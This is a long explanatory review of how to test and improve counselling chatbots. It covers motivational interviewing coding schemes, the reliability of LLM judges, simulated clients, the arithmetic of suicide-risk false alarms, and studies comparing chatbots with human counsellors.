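| Which type it was (open or closed, simple or complex), or none | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| The same, but only for remarks where at least one coder saw one | 0.54 | 0.32 |
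| How many there were in the whole conversation | 0.997 | 0.991 |

The coders agreed almost perfectly on how many reflections each conversation contained, although they often disagreed about which remarks were reflections. This can happen because opposite mistakes cancel out in a total. The intraclass correlations also describe the average of all ten coders, and for a single coder the figure for reflections would be about 0.92.

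*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for two coders who applied MITI to 100 transcripts. The intraclass correlation was 0.99 for questions and 0.94 for complex reflections, but the coders agreed exactly only 61% and 56% of the time. The correlation was only 0.42 for attempts to share control with the client, which were rarer. The sample included 15 transcripts that the researchers had deliberately made confrontational, and mixing very different conversations raises the intraclass correlation.

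High agreement on totals is enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot over many conversations, but it is weak evidence that the checker is reliable enough for live review, where it has to be right about each individual reply.

### How AutoMISC goes wrong

Ali and colleagues tested AutoMISC on ten conversations between smokers and a chatbot and on ten human counselling sessions. Four students without formal MI training labelled both sets. After a two-hour meeting with MI clinicians, the students' agreement (kappa) on the specific counsellor codes rose from 0.54 to 0.70 on a new batch of chatbot conversations. On the human sessions, which were full of interruptions and transcription errors, kappa was 0.47.

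AutoMISC classified the chatbot's questions very well, correctly labelling 78 of 79 open questions and 68 of 75 closed ones. In the human sessions, though, it labelled 40 of 132 closed questions as open. It also made opposite errors on reflections, labelling 31 of the chatbot's 134 simple reflections as complex and 59 of the human counsellors' 85 complex reflections as simple.

The counts that Ali and colleagues published make it possible to work out what these errors do to the summary scores:

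| | From the students' labels | From AutoMISC's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions as a share of all questions, chatbot | 51% | 54% |
| Open questions as a share of all questions, human counsellors | 41% | 58% |
| Complex reflections as a share of all reflections, chatbot | 24% | 38% |
| Complex reflections as a share of all reflections, human counsellors | 38% | 10% |

According to the students, the human counsellors used a larger share of complex reflections than the chatbot did, but by AutoMISC's count they used a much smaller share than the chatbot. A developer who used AutoMISC to compare a chatbot with human counsellors could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who used human raters.

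AutoMISC was also poor at recognising advice given without permission. In the human sessions, it correctly labelled four of 31 instances and put another six under codes for other behaviour that MI discourages, such as giving orders. The chatbot conversations contained almost no behaviour of this kind, so the good results there don't show that AutoMISC would recognise it.

Bad replies are therefore as useful for testing a checker as for clarifying the rules, and a developer needs plenty of them. If a checker catches 18 of 20 bad replies, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

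These results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may well do better. Smaller models that the researchers ran on a laptop chose the right specific counsellor code about 55% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4.1. This gap matters to developers who would rather run a model themselves than send users' messages to another company.

### How researchers validated the PAIR-SAFE judge

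*PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM judge that applies MITI in live review. To validate the judge, the researchers ran it on 259 human counselling sessions that annotators had already labelled good (155) or poor (104). It gave the good sessions an average of 3.62 out of 5 for empathy and the poor ones 2.07, with similar gaps on the other global ratings.

This was a fairly easy test, because the counsellors in the poor sessions tended to be directive or confrontational. Ali and colleagues used AutoMISC's labels to sort almost the same set of sessions into good and poor. The share of remarks consistent with MI was enough on its own to classify 87% of them correctly. The reflection-to-question ratio classified 70% correctly, compared with 60% for calling every session good.

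An automatic checker has a harder time telling good counselling from better counselling. Zhu and colleagues tested two MI chatbots on the more guarded of their simulated clients. One chatbot got the client to commit to a next step in 23% of conversations, and the other did so in 99%. An LLM judge gave the first an overall MITI rating of 3.81 and the second 4.37, a modest gap for such different results.

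Kim and colleagues also compared their judge with a clinician who co-wrote the paper and coded 50 of the sessions. The correlation was 0.80 for the number of questions, 0.71 for empathy, 0.70 for simple reflections and 0.54 for complex ones. For the percentage of complex reflections, it was only 0.21. The paper marks this as highly significant, but with 50 sessions a correlation at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

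The comparison also relies on one clinician, and another might have coded the sessions differently. These correlations compare only how the judge and the clinician ranked the sessions, so they would stay the same if the judge rated every session a full point too high.

In the validation, the good sessions contained an average of 11.07 questions and the poor ones 6.86, so a cap on the number of questions in a conversation would have penalised the better counsellors. Longer conversations may explain part of the difference. In Wu and colleagues' collection, the good conversations averaged about 80 remarks from both speakers and the poor ones about 37, while questions made up similar shares of the counsellors' remarks (28% in good conversations and 32% in poor ones). The shares of reflections differed much more, at 28% and 7%.

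These figures aren't evidence against a limit of one question per reply, because that limit doesn't cap the total number of questions. However, the good sessions averaged 0.88 reflections per question, below the MITI threshold of one for fair practice, which is a reason not to treat the MITI thresholds as a pass mark.

There is less evidence that the judge can assess a single reply. Kim and colleagues tried it on a benchmark of one-off answers to people seeking counselling. Good and poor answers contained about the same numbers of questions and reflections, but their global ratings differed, with good answers averaging 3.37 for empathy and poor ones 2.69. A live checker should therefore rely more on ratings, or on specific prohibitions, than on counts. In live review, the judge saw only the four most recent turns, so it could miss that a user had agreed to advice earlier.

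The judge's instructions greatly affected how many replies it sent back for rewriting. When Kim and colleagues asked a judge to look for safety, helpfulness and empathy in general, it sent back 0.39% of replies. The judge with MITI guidelines sent back 32.67%. This shows that a vague instruction can make a checker nearly useless, but it doesn't show that a third of the replies needed rewriting.

### When clinicians disagree

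OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If half the replies were undesirable, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, and 71% to 77% would correspond to a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of only 0.42 to 0.54.

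The 71% to 77% agreement between clinicians limits how often a developer can expect a checker to agree with any one of them. Suppose each clinician independently matches the profession's majority view with probability *p*. Two clinicians then agree when both match it or neither does, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For this to equal 71% to 77%, *p* must be about 82% to 87%. A checker that always gave the majority view would therefore agree with any one clinician only about 82% to 87% of the time. If a company reports 95% agreement with a clinician on replies like these, the test cases were probably easy, or the checker has learned that one person's preferences.

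Disagreement among clinicians also makes a compliance score harder to interpret. In October 2025, OpenAI's automated tests rated an updated GPT-5 as complying with the company's guidelines in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. A rise of that size probably reflects a real improvement, but a developer shouldn't read much into a change from 91% to 92% when clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of such replies.

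Agreement between LLM judges doesn't show that they agree with people. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three coders with counselling training rated how well replies kept to the goal of the conversation. Their average kappa was 0.13, while two LLM judges reached 0.73 with each other. The judges may have agreed because they had learned similar habits from similar text. Shared mistakes don't explain all of their agreement, though, because when the coders compared pairs of replies and had a clear preference, the majority sided with the main judge on 76% of pairs for keeping to the goal and 71% for attunement to the client.

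### Choosing a checker for each rule

The six example rules need different checkers:

| Rule | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| One question per reply | Pattern matching | Requests without a question mark, and two questions that share one |
| Reflect before asking | LLM judge | Doubtful cases, since experts also disagree about what counts |
| No assumed motive, diagnosis or identity | LLM judge, with people reading a sample | Neither MITI nor MISC has a code for this |
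| Advice only by agreement | LLM judge that sees the whole conversation | Missed violations, which were common with AutoMISC |
| Direct risk question after a hint of danger | Detector for the hint, then an LLM judge for the reply | False alarms and missed hints |
| Information before reflection | LLM judge | Replies that give information without answering the question |

People should read some of the replies that passed as well as those that failed. A developer who reads only the failed replies will find the checker's false alarms but not the violations it missed.

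### False alarms about suicide

The rule on danger depends on detecting something rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, so it catches 90% of those messages, and 99% specificity, so it correctly ignores 99% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would produce these results:

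| | Signs of suicidal thinking | No signs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 450 | 9,995 |
| No alarm | 50 | 989,505 |

Only 450 of the 10,445 alarms (4.3%) are correct, even though the detector seems very accurate. It would need a specificity of about 99.955% for half its alarms to be correct.

This many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the chatbot ask a gentle question. It would unnecessarily ask roughly 22 people for each person it was right to ask, but they could say no and carry on, and research has found no harm from asking once. If each alarm sent the police or an ambulance, the same detector would send them to 9,995 people who had shown no sign of suicidal thinking. Many of the other 450 would probably not be in immediate danger either, because the signs include implicit ones. So an alarm should lead to a question, and the chatbot should urge someone to contact emergency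 services based on what they say, not on the alarm.

Gentle questions can also become a nuisance. If 1% of messages set off a false alarm, someone who sends 50 messages an evening would get an unnecessary question about every other evening. A developer could reduce this by having an LLM judge read the conversation after each alarm and decide whether to ask. If the judge kept 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 29% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the number of missed messages would rise from 50 to 95 out of 500, which is a large increase to accept for sparing other users a question.

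These numbers also depend on who uses the chatbot. On a service for people in crisis, where perhaps 5% of messages contain such signs, 83% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. The rest would be false, so the chatbot should still ask before it does anything more drastic.

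## How chatbots question and listen in tests

A developer should test how a chatbot already behaves before giving it any rules. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a rule changed anything, and may waste time forbidding something the chatbot never did. The test conversations can come from real people, prepared messages or software that plays a person.

### What each kind of test can show

In the simplest test, a scripted case, the developer sends the same message to several chatbots and compares the replies. This is easy to run and repeat, and it suits any rule that a single reply can break, such as the rule against assuming a diagnosis. It can't show what happens after the person answers, which is where the psychiatric intake chatbot failed. A more realistic version gives the chatbot the first part of a real counselling transcript and has it write the next reply. But the client's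 next line in the transcript responds to the human counsellor, so this test also has to stop after one reply.

To simulate a client, a developer gives a language model a description of a person, and the model replies as that person to whatever the chatbot says. The model can hold hundreds of conversations in a night, including ones about suicide, without putting anyone at risk. These tests show how a chatbot behaves over a whole conversation, but not whether it would help anyone.

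Experts can judge things that counts don't measure, such as whether advice is safe to follow. But they are expensive, often disagree, and can't say how a reply felt to the person who got it.

Only trials with people can show that a chatbot helps. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, cite a randomised trial in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell more among people who used a chatbot trained with experts' help than among people on a waiting list. A trial like this tests the whole chatbot, so it can't show how much the chatbot's way of asking questions contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare two versions that differ only in how they ask questions.

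### How simulated clients differ from real ones

Simulated clients are usually too easy to counsel. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, compared 64 text chats in which a student played the client with 74 in which a language model did, all based on the same case descriptions. The students used 59% of their sentences to explain the problem and 11% to work on solving it, compared with 45% and 18% for the model. Rudolph and colleagues think this is because the model readily disclosed the problem described in its instructions, which left less to explore.

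The trainee counsellors also used factual reflections more often with the simulated clients (36% of their sentences) than with the students (26%). Some of the trainees who met the simulated clients came from a different course, which may explain part of the gap. But how often a chatbot reflects probably depends partly on who it is talking to, so a developer should compare two chatbots only on the same clients. The study used an older, fairly small model, and its human clients were students acting a part, who may also differ from people in real distress.

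Zhu and colleagues wrote profiles of 83 smokers based on their conversations with a counselling chatbot, then had language models play the smokers. The ordinary simulated clients stated facts that weren't in their profiles in 55% of their turns, compared with 7% for the real smokers. The comparison favours the real smokers, because the researchers extracted the profiles from what those people had said. But a simulated client that makes up facts in over half its turns is still a problem for a developer who wants to check whether a chatbot's reflections are accurate.

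The ordinary simulated clients were also easy to persuade. Zhu and colleagues instructed one chatbot to be confrontational, and it still got 89% of them to commit to a next step, compared with 94% for a chatbot that practised motivational interviewing (MI). A developer relying on these results might conclude that arguing with people works about as well as listening to them.

The researchers therefore built a stricter client that reveals at most one new fact per turn, and only when asked. It refuses to discuss next steps until it has talked through its mixed feelings about smoking and begun to lean towards quitting, and it ends the conversation if the chatbot keeps pushing. With this client, the confrontational chatbot never got a commitment, and the MI chatbot's success rate fell to 23%.

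The zero does not show that confrontation fails with smokers, because the software makes the client refuse, or defend smoking, whenever the chatbot departs from MI. The confrontational chatbot therefore had almost no chance. Tests with a client built on MI theory can show whether a chatbot follows the theory, but not whether the theory is right. The other MI chatbot nearly always succeeded with the stricter client, but it received live signals about the client's internal state, which a chatbot talking to a real smoker would have to guess.

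A simulated client who discloses things readily can mislead a developer. Nadia mentioned her childhood only because she was correcting the counsellor's wrong guess. A simulated Nadia with that childhood in her profile might well mention it in her second message, and the developer would not see that a wrong guess can prompt such a disclosure.

### Seven simulated caregivers and four chatbots

Fonseca and colleagues studied how chatbots treat someone who has just had bad news. Their seven simulated clients were caregivers with no family or friends to turn to, who had each learned that day that a close relative had dementia. The caregivers differed in personality, ways of coping, resilience, confidence that they could cope, and how much they resisted being told what to do. One pair differed only in gender, and another only in age.

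GPT-4.1 played all seven caregivers. Each caregiver talked to four chatbots, which ran on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 with a minimal system prompt. GPT-5.4 judged the 28 conversations. Newer models have since replaced all four, and companies add their own instructions and safeguards, so the results don't describe the chatbots that people use now.

The researchers first checked whether the caregivers' profiles came through in what they wrote. Four language models read the conversations without seeing the profiles and estimated each trait. Their estimates correlated with the intended levels at 0.78, compared with 0.41 when the caregivers had no profile. The share of estimates in the right band (low, medium or high) rose less, from 53% without profiles to 63% with them. The caregivers therefore differed roughly as planned, but this doesn't show that real people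 with those traits would write the same way.

| Average per conversation | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Medium | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in each chatbot reply | 313 | 354 | 587 | 276 |
| Chatbot's words for each word from the caregiver | 1.84 | 1.88 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| Replies that offered solutions too early | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Replies that claimed to understand without showing it | 0 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0 |
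| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.79 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Crisis skills (0 to 36) | 22.9 | 31.1 | 19.6 | 28.3 |
| MITI relational score (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

All four chatbots wrote more than the caregivers did, and 89% of the chatbots' replies were longer than 160 words. Fonseca and colleagues consider this a serious fault, because people under acute stress can take in less new information. Someone who has just heard a dementia diagnosis may not finish a 300-word reply.

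All four chatbots also offered solutions before they had explored the caregiver's situation. Fonseca and colleagues describe this as a shared failing, but it was much more frequent in Mistral Medium. The published counts of long replies imply that a conversation contained about five chatbot replies on average. On that estimate, Mistral Medium offered solutions too early in most of its replies, while the other three did so in about one reply in five, or fewer.

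The chatbots rarely showed two faults that the researchers had expected. The judge found no reply that rushed past a caregiver's emotion, and empty reassurance appeared at most 0.3 times per conversation. So the chatbots generally acknowledged the caregiver's distress but then went on for too long.

The judge estimated how the caregivers felt from only their first two and last two messages. Stress and negative feelings fell with all four chatbots, and the researchers detected no difference between them, though with seven caregivers they could easily have missed one. The researchers also warn that the drop may not mean much, because a language model playing a caregiver may just pick up the tone of the chatbot it is talking to.

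### Two measures that disagree

Of the four chatbots tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for crisis skills but had the lowest ratio of reflections to questions. GPT-4.1 had the highest ratio but came third for crisis skills.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the judge counted. Unlike a MITI coder, the judge gave each reply at most one code, so a chatbot that often reflected and then asked a question in the same reply could end up with a very low ratio. Mistral Medium's ratio is even less informative, because the judge recorded no questions in five of its seven conversations. Fonseca and colleagues treat the ratios as descriptive and leave them out of their overall score.

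That overall score averages four areas: emotional change, support for the person's psychological needs, quality of the support, and conduct. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest with 65 out of 100, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 60, and Mistral Medium scored lowest with 35. The order at the top depends on how much weight each area gets, and Claude would rank first if crisis skills counted most.

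A single LLM judge produced nearly all these scores, and no human rated any of the conversations. The judge comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, although it didn't rank GPT-4.1 first. The word counts are the most reliable result because they don't depend on a judge. Mistral Medium's low scores are also fairly convincing, since they appear on most measures.

### Chatbots and human counsellors

The Imperial College study had no human counsellors, so it can't show whether a person would have done better. An earlier study, *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), compared responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, all now long out of date, with 259 human MI sessions labelled good or poor. The models talked with simulated clients and also continued real transcripts for one reply.

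GPT-4 engaged in problem-solving 32 percentage points more often than the average human counsellor, and 27 points more often than even the counsellors in the poor sessions. The smaller Llama 2 model had the smallest gap, at 8.5 points above the human average. Frequent problem-solving is a habit of bad counsellors, but the models also reflected clients' needs and strengths more than the poor counsellors did, as good counsellors do.

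Chiu and colleagues suggest that chatbots give this advice because of how companies train them. The training uses human feedback that rewards helping users with their tasks, so a model may treat sadness as another task. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The software that labelled the counsellors' behaviour was only moderately accurate, with an F1 of 0.58 across 13 categories, so small differences in the results are unreliable. Labelling errors are less likely to explain a gap of 32 points. The study recorded what the models did and when, but not how well they did it.

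Chatbots gave advice early in both studies, although the studies used different models and methods. The rule on advice therefore addresses something chatbots really do, which makes it a good candidate for a developer's first rule. The case for requiring more reflections is weaker, because chatbots may already produce plenty.

### Leading, reassuring and assuming

Two audits from 2026 looked for subtler faults in single replies. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, for 17 traits that a clinician might show. An LLM judge scored each model's replies to invented patients from 0 to 100 for each trait. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to strengthen the trait. They called a trait a default if the replies scored at least 70 before the change and only slightly higher after it.

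Both models showed empathy and humility about the limits of their knowledge by default. Their defaults included none of the ten traits that a psychologist had marked as undesirable, such as a leading style and premature reassurance. An exploratory stance wasn't a default either, though the psychologist considered it desirable in moderation. This fits the finding that chatbots tend to advise before they explore.

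These results don't show that the models rarely lead people or falsely reassure them. A model whose replies averaged 60 out of 100 for premature reassurance would still be classed as not having it by default. One of the two models was also the judge, so it scored its own replies.

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, looked at assumptions about identity. They took 50 questions sent to a counselling website and used three versions of each: the original, one that began with a statement that the person was straight, and one that began with a statement such as "I am a lesbian." They gave each version to ChatGPT 5.3 three times in March 2026 and recorded a behaviour if it appeared in any of the three replies.

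ChatGPT mentioned the person's identity in its answers to 39 of the 50 questions in the LGBTQIA+ version and two of the 50 in the straight version. Its practical advice was much the same in both. Someone who opens with their identity may well want the chatbot to respond to it, so mentioning it isn't necessarily a fault. People also rarely announce that they are straight, so the two versions are less equivalent than they look.

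The stronger evidence comes from nine questions where ChatGPT dwelt on an LGBTQIA+ identity that was irrelevant to the problem. It never dwelt on sexuality or gender identity when the person was straight. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT talked about social pressure on gay men and the use of humour as a shield. It told another, who was depressed because of chronic pain, "Don't isolate, especially as a gay man." The study counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of three replies, which makes it look more common than it would be in a single conversation, but this applies equally to both versions of the questions.

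The example rule on assumptions wouldn't rule out these replies, because the users had stated their identity themselves. ChatGPT added the link between that identity and the problem. A developer could extend the rule so that the chatbot doesn't use a user's identity to explain their distress unless the user has made that connection.

The worst reply broke the rule as it stands. A woman asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop, and whether her medication might be causing them. ChatGPT answered as though she had said she was bisexual and was troubled by it, and didn't address the voices. ChatGPT can carry details over from earlier chats, so this one may have come from another of the researchers' tests. If so, the reply would be weak evidence of how often ChatGPT invents an identity, though its effect on the woman would be the same.

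### What people want from a conversation

Judges and experts can miss what users care about. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 31 people talk to five coaching chatbots about topics such as sleep, fitness and everyday habits, for a total of 155 conversations. All five ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. One was told only to act as a health coach and tended to give advice immediately. Two mostly asked questions. The other two asked some questions but had a separate step for deciding when to make a recommendation and when to finish.

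The questioning coach and the balanced coach each came in a simple version and an expert version. Professional coaches helped shape the expert versions, which explored the person's goals and obstacles, listened actively and offered encouragement.

| Coach | Share of people who ranked it first or second | Conversations that users had to cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, expert | 61% | 16–19% |
| Balanced, simple | 58% | 16–19% |
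| Advice first | 42% | 26% |
| Questions, simple | 35% | 58% |
| Questions, expert | 3% | 71% |

The expert questioning coach ranked last in the paper's detailed results and later discussion, although one passage swaps the two lowest rankings.

The two expert versions had the same coaching instructions, but one came first and the other last. Exploring and encouraging seem to have annoyed people when the coach kept asking questions and was slow to recommend anything. One participant said the conversation felt one-sided, and another had to bring the coach back to the original topic. A chatbot that followed every piece of advice about open questions could fail in the same way. However, these people had come for coaching, and someone who is grieving may prefer to talk without getting a recommendation.

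The coaching study also casts doubt on the Imperial College measure of who talks more. Its real users typically wrote about 14 words per message, while the simulated caregivers in the Imperial study wrote roughly 150 to 190, judging by that study's reply lengths and ratios. The two balanced coaches wrote nearly five times as many words as their users, a higher ratio than Mistral Medium's, and people liked them best. So in text, a chatbot that writes more than its user isn't necessarily failing to listen. Limiting the length of replies makes more sense than limiting the ratio. The balanced coaches typically wrote 65 to 71 words per reply, about a quarter of the shortest average in the Imperial study.

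Srinivas and colleagues also compared users' ratings with those of experts and an LLM judge. On four questionnaires, the intraclass correlation between the judge and users ranged from 0.16 to 0.41. The experts agreed with users more closely on three of the four, with correlations reaching about 0.5. On the questions about motivational interviewing, the experts' correlation with users was only 0.25, about the same as the judge's. The judge was an older model, and a newer one might do better, but even the experts couldn't tell very well from a transcript how the conversation had felt to users.

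*Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023), a controlled experiment, also supported combining questions with advice. The researchers asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. They randomly assigned each person to write a diary entry or talk to a chatbot that asked only questions, gave only advice or did both. Two raters who didn't know each person's group counted the reasons and strategies the person discussed.

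People whose chatbot combined questions with advice discussed significantly more reasons than people in any other group. They also revealed more about themselves than people who got only advice. Some people who got only questions found them hard to answer, or felt that the conversation was making no progress. Eight of the 20 people in the advice group complained that the messages were too long, compared with three of 19 in the combined group.

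Participants' ratings of how deeply they had thought didn't differ between the groups. Park and colleagues attribute this to people being poor judges of their own thinking, but it could also mean that the extra reasons made little difference to the participants. The study didn't check whether anyone later made a better decision, and choosing a career is very different from being in acute distress.

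Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, surveyed 114 people whose partners had used technology to monitor, harass or control them. The participants read chatbots' answers to other survivors' questions and rated how confident they would be in following the advice. Two of the chatbots ran on general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two were specialised services for abuse survivors.

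Most participants felt at least somewhat confident, but 72 comments were about fear that following the advice would provoke the abuser, and 71 were about overwhelming answers. One answer ran to 692 words. Sixty-eight participants raised emotional concerns, such as panic that would make it hard to think clearly, and survivors preferred encouraging language to a neutral tone. They therefore wanted short answers that offered warmth as well as practical steps.

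Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether advice is safe. Experts judged 86% of the answers to be inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, often because they didn't warn that a sudden change, such as locking the abuser out of an account, could make the abuse worse. Participants were no more confident in the answers experts considered faultless than in the rest, although only 22 were faultless. A developer testing advice about danger needs experts to check whether it is safe and people who have faced similar danger to say whether they could follow it.

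These answers were all single replies, so the chatbots had no chance to ask anything first. In a conversation, a chatbot could ask, "Could he see what you're typing on this phone?" The question is closed, and the answer determines which advice is safe to give.

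## Getting a chatbot to follow the rules

A developer who has rules and a way to check them still has to get the chatbot to follow them. The developer can put the rules in the system prompt, add a planning step that chooses the next move before the chatbot writes its reply, train the model, or review replies live to catch bad ones before users see them.

Changing a prompt takes almost no work. Adding a planning step makes every reply slower. Training takes data, computing power and a new round of testing. Live review means running another model on every reply for as long as the chatbot is in use. It makes sense to try the least demanding methods first and move on only if the chatbot still breaks an important rule.

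### Norms that a company has already written

A developer's rules add to the norms that the model's maker has already tried to train into it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In conversations about mental health, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings and help them explore what they are experiencing, "rather than focusing on 'fixing' the problem". It shouldn't offer unrealistic reassurance, pretend to know what the user is going through, give a diagnosis or recommend a specific treatment. A counsellor trained in motivational interviewing (MI) would agree with most of this, and would recognise the urge to fix a person's problem.

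The sample replies are further from what counsellors learn. In one example, a user in the United States writes that they have let everyone down again and might actually kill themselves. The reply that OpenAI marks as compliant offers sympathy, suggests reaching out to someone the user trusts and gives two crisis contacts, but it doesn't ask a question. It tells the user what to do "if you're in immediate danger", whereas a crisis counsellor would ask whether they are.

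In another example, a user feels like giving up on their friends. The approved reply includes "Have you thought about telling them how you feel", which is advice phrased as a question, like "Have you looked into respite care?" A model that learns from both the text and the examples gets conflicting instructions about whether to try to fix the user's problem.

These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 update covered, among other things, teenagers' relationships with the chatbot, false premises and the model's limits. Neither summary mentions a change to the general mental health guidance, but both updates included small edits that OpenAI doesn't list.

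OpenAI also wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer when a user asks about a personal decision, such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" It should help the user think the decision through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. This is reasonable, since ChatGPT has heard only one side of the relationship and won't live with the result. But users in the coaching study disliked a chatbot that kept asking questions and rarely recommended anything, so the questions need to move the user toward a decision.

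The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and its mental health guidance is a default that a developer or user can explicitly override. A developer who disagrees with the guidance can therefore require the direct risk question that the sample reply lacks, but a careless developer can also remove protections. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the document, so a developer has to test whether a model follows a rule before relying on it.

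### Instructions in the prompt

Instructions in a system prompt can strongly affect which replies a model is likely to give, though they don't change the model itself. *Rolling With Resistance* tested one such instruction on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 142 counselling conversations that ended with the client defending the status quo. The instruction was to "roll with resistance", which in MI means accepting the client's reluctance without arguing or dropping the subject. An LLM judge compared the replies with and without the instruction, and found the instructed reply more respectful of the client's position 81% of the time.

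A prompted chatbot can also follow the easy part of a norm and miss the rest. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on simulated clients. One was GPT-4o with only a description of the MI task in its prompt. About 92% of its questions were open, compared with 52% for human counsellors in good demonstration sessions. But it made only 0.28 reflections per question, while the counsellors made 1.28. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step before replying raised the ratio only to 0.30.

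So an instruction to ask open questions would not have helped this chatbot, which needed to be told to ask fewer questions. A developer should write the prompt after the first tests, to correct the mistakes they reveal. A specific rule such as "Leave at least every other reply without a question" is also easier to check than "listen more".

Prompted chatbots may slip back into giving advice, especially when users ask for it. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o whose prompt contained five excerpts from motivational interviewing (MI) conversations. When real people talked to it about something they wanted to change, about 65% of its sentences gave information or advice or confronted the user. MI rules allow most of this, but 9.8% of all its sentences either confronted the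 user or tried to persuade them without permission.

Newer models may be much better at this. In their PAIR-SAFE study of live review, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-6-Sol a detailed MI prompt and had it talk with simulated clients. Even without review, it persuaded without permission or confronted the client in only about 1 in 200 replies. The two results aren't directly comparable, because simulated clients may be less insistent than people who want an answer, and an LLM judge counted the lapses. But a developer should check whether a current model still has this problem before adopting a more elaborate solution.

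*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers Towards the Decision to Quit* (Mahmood, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of a prompted MI chatbot with real smokers. The team developed the chatbot, MIBot, with clinicians who specialise in MI. Before talking to MIBot and again a week later, 106 smokers rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that they could quit. Their average rating rose by 1.7 points. An automatic scoring system classed 98% of the chatbot's remarks as consistent with MI, but the smokers rated its empathy lower than people typically rate the empathy of human counsellors.

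The trial had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from taking part in a study about quitting, or from answering the same question twice. It also can't show that following MI helped, because a chatbot that simply gave good advice about quitting might have done as well. The result is still encouraging for the use of prompts, because MIBot complied with counselling norms almost all the time with real smokers.

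### Choosing the next move first

An ordinary chatbot decides to reflect and writes the reflection at the same time. Adding a planning step separates the two, so that one run of a language model decides what kind of reply to give and another writes it.

Zeng and Nakano's system, SGR-MI, writes each reply in three steps. First, it updates a structured record of the conversation, which has entries for the user's goals, problems, experiences and plans. An entry for a problem can include the harm it does and why the user thinks it needs to change. Next, the system chooses a move, such as a question or a reflection, and the entries the reply should be about. If the move is a question, it also specifies what to find out. To help it choose, the system looks up the five most similar moments in a small collection of real MI conversations. Finally, it writes the reply.

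For Nadia, the record might contain a goal (bedtime with her son) and a problem (she falls asleep first), but nothing yet about what she has tried. The system could then plan a question about that. Using the record makes the system less likely to ask for something she has already said, and a developer can read the plan to find out where a bad question came from.

Zeng and Nakano had 192 people each hold a typed conversation of at least 20 messages with one of four systems. Trained annotators then labelled the systems' sentences. The table compares three of the systems, all running on GPT-4o.

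| | Prompt with examples | SGR-MI without the choice of move | Full SGR-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that persuaded without permission or confronted | 9.8% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Sentences that were questions or reflections | 11.7% | 46.1% | 86.6% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.06 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| System's share of all the words | 71.5% | 58.3% | 59.6% |

Keeping a record wasn't enough by itself. Without the step that chose a move, the system broke the rules of motivational interviewing (MI) even more often than the prompted system did. The full system had no such breaches.

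The reflection-to-question ratio is misleading here. The prompted system had the best ratio of the three only because it made few reflections and asked only slightly more questions. Nearly nine in ten of its sentences were neither. A developer who looked only at the ratio would have chosen the system that used these two listening skills least.

Users of the prompted system reported feeling more motivated than users of SGR-MI. Zeng and Nakano see this as a sign of overreliance, because people liked receiving solutions and kept asking for more. They argue that thinking for oneself is harder and less pleasant, but better for lasting change.

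That may be true, but the study doesn't show it. Overreliance means following advice one should have questioned, and nobody checked whether the advice was bad or whether anyone followed it. Each person also had only one conversation, so the study can't show who changed anything later. A simpler explanation is that some people wanted suggestions and were pleased to get them.

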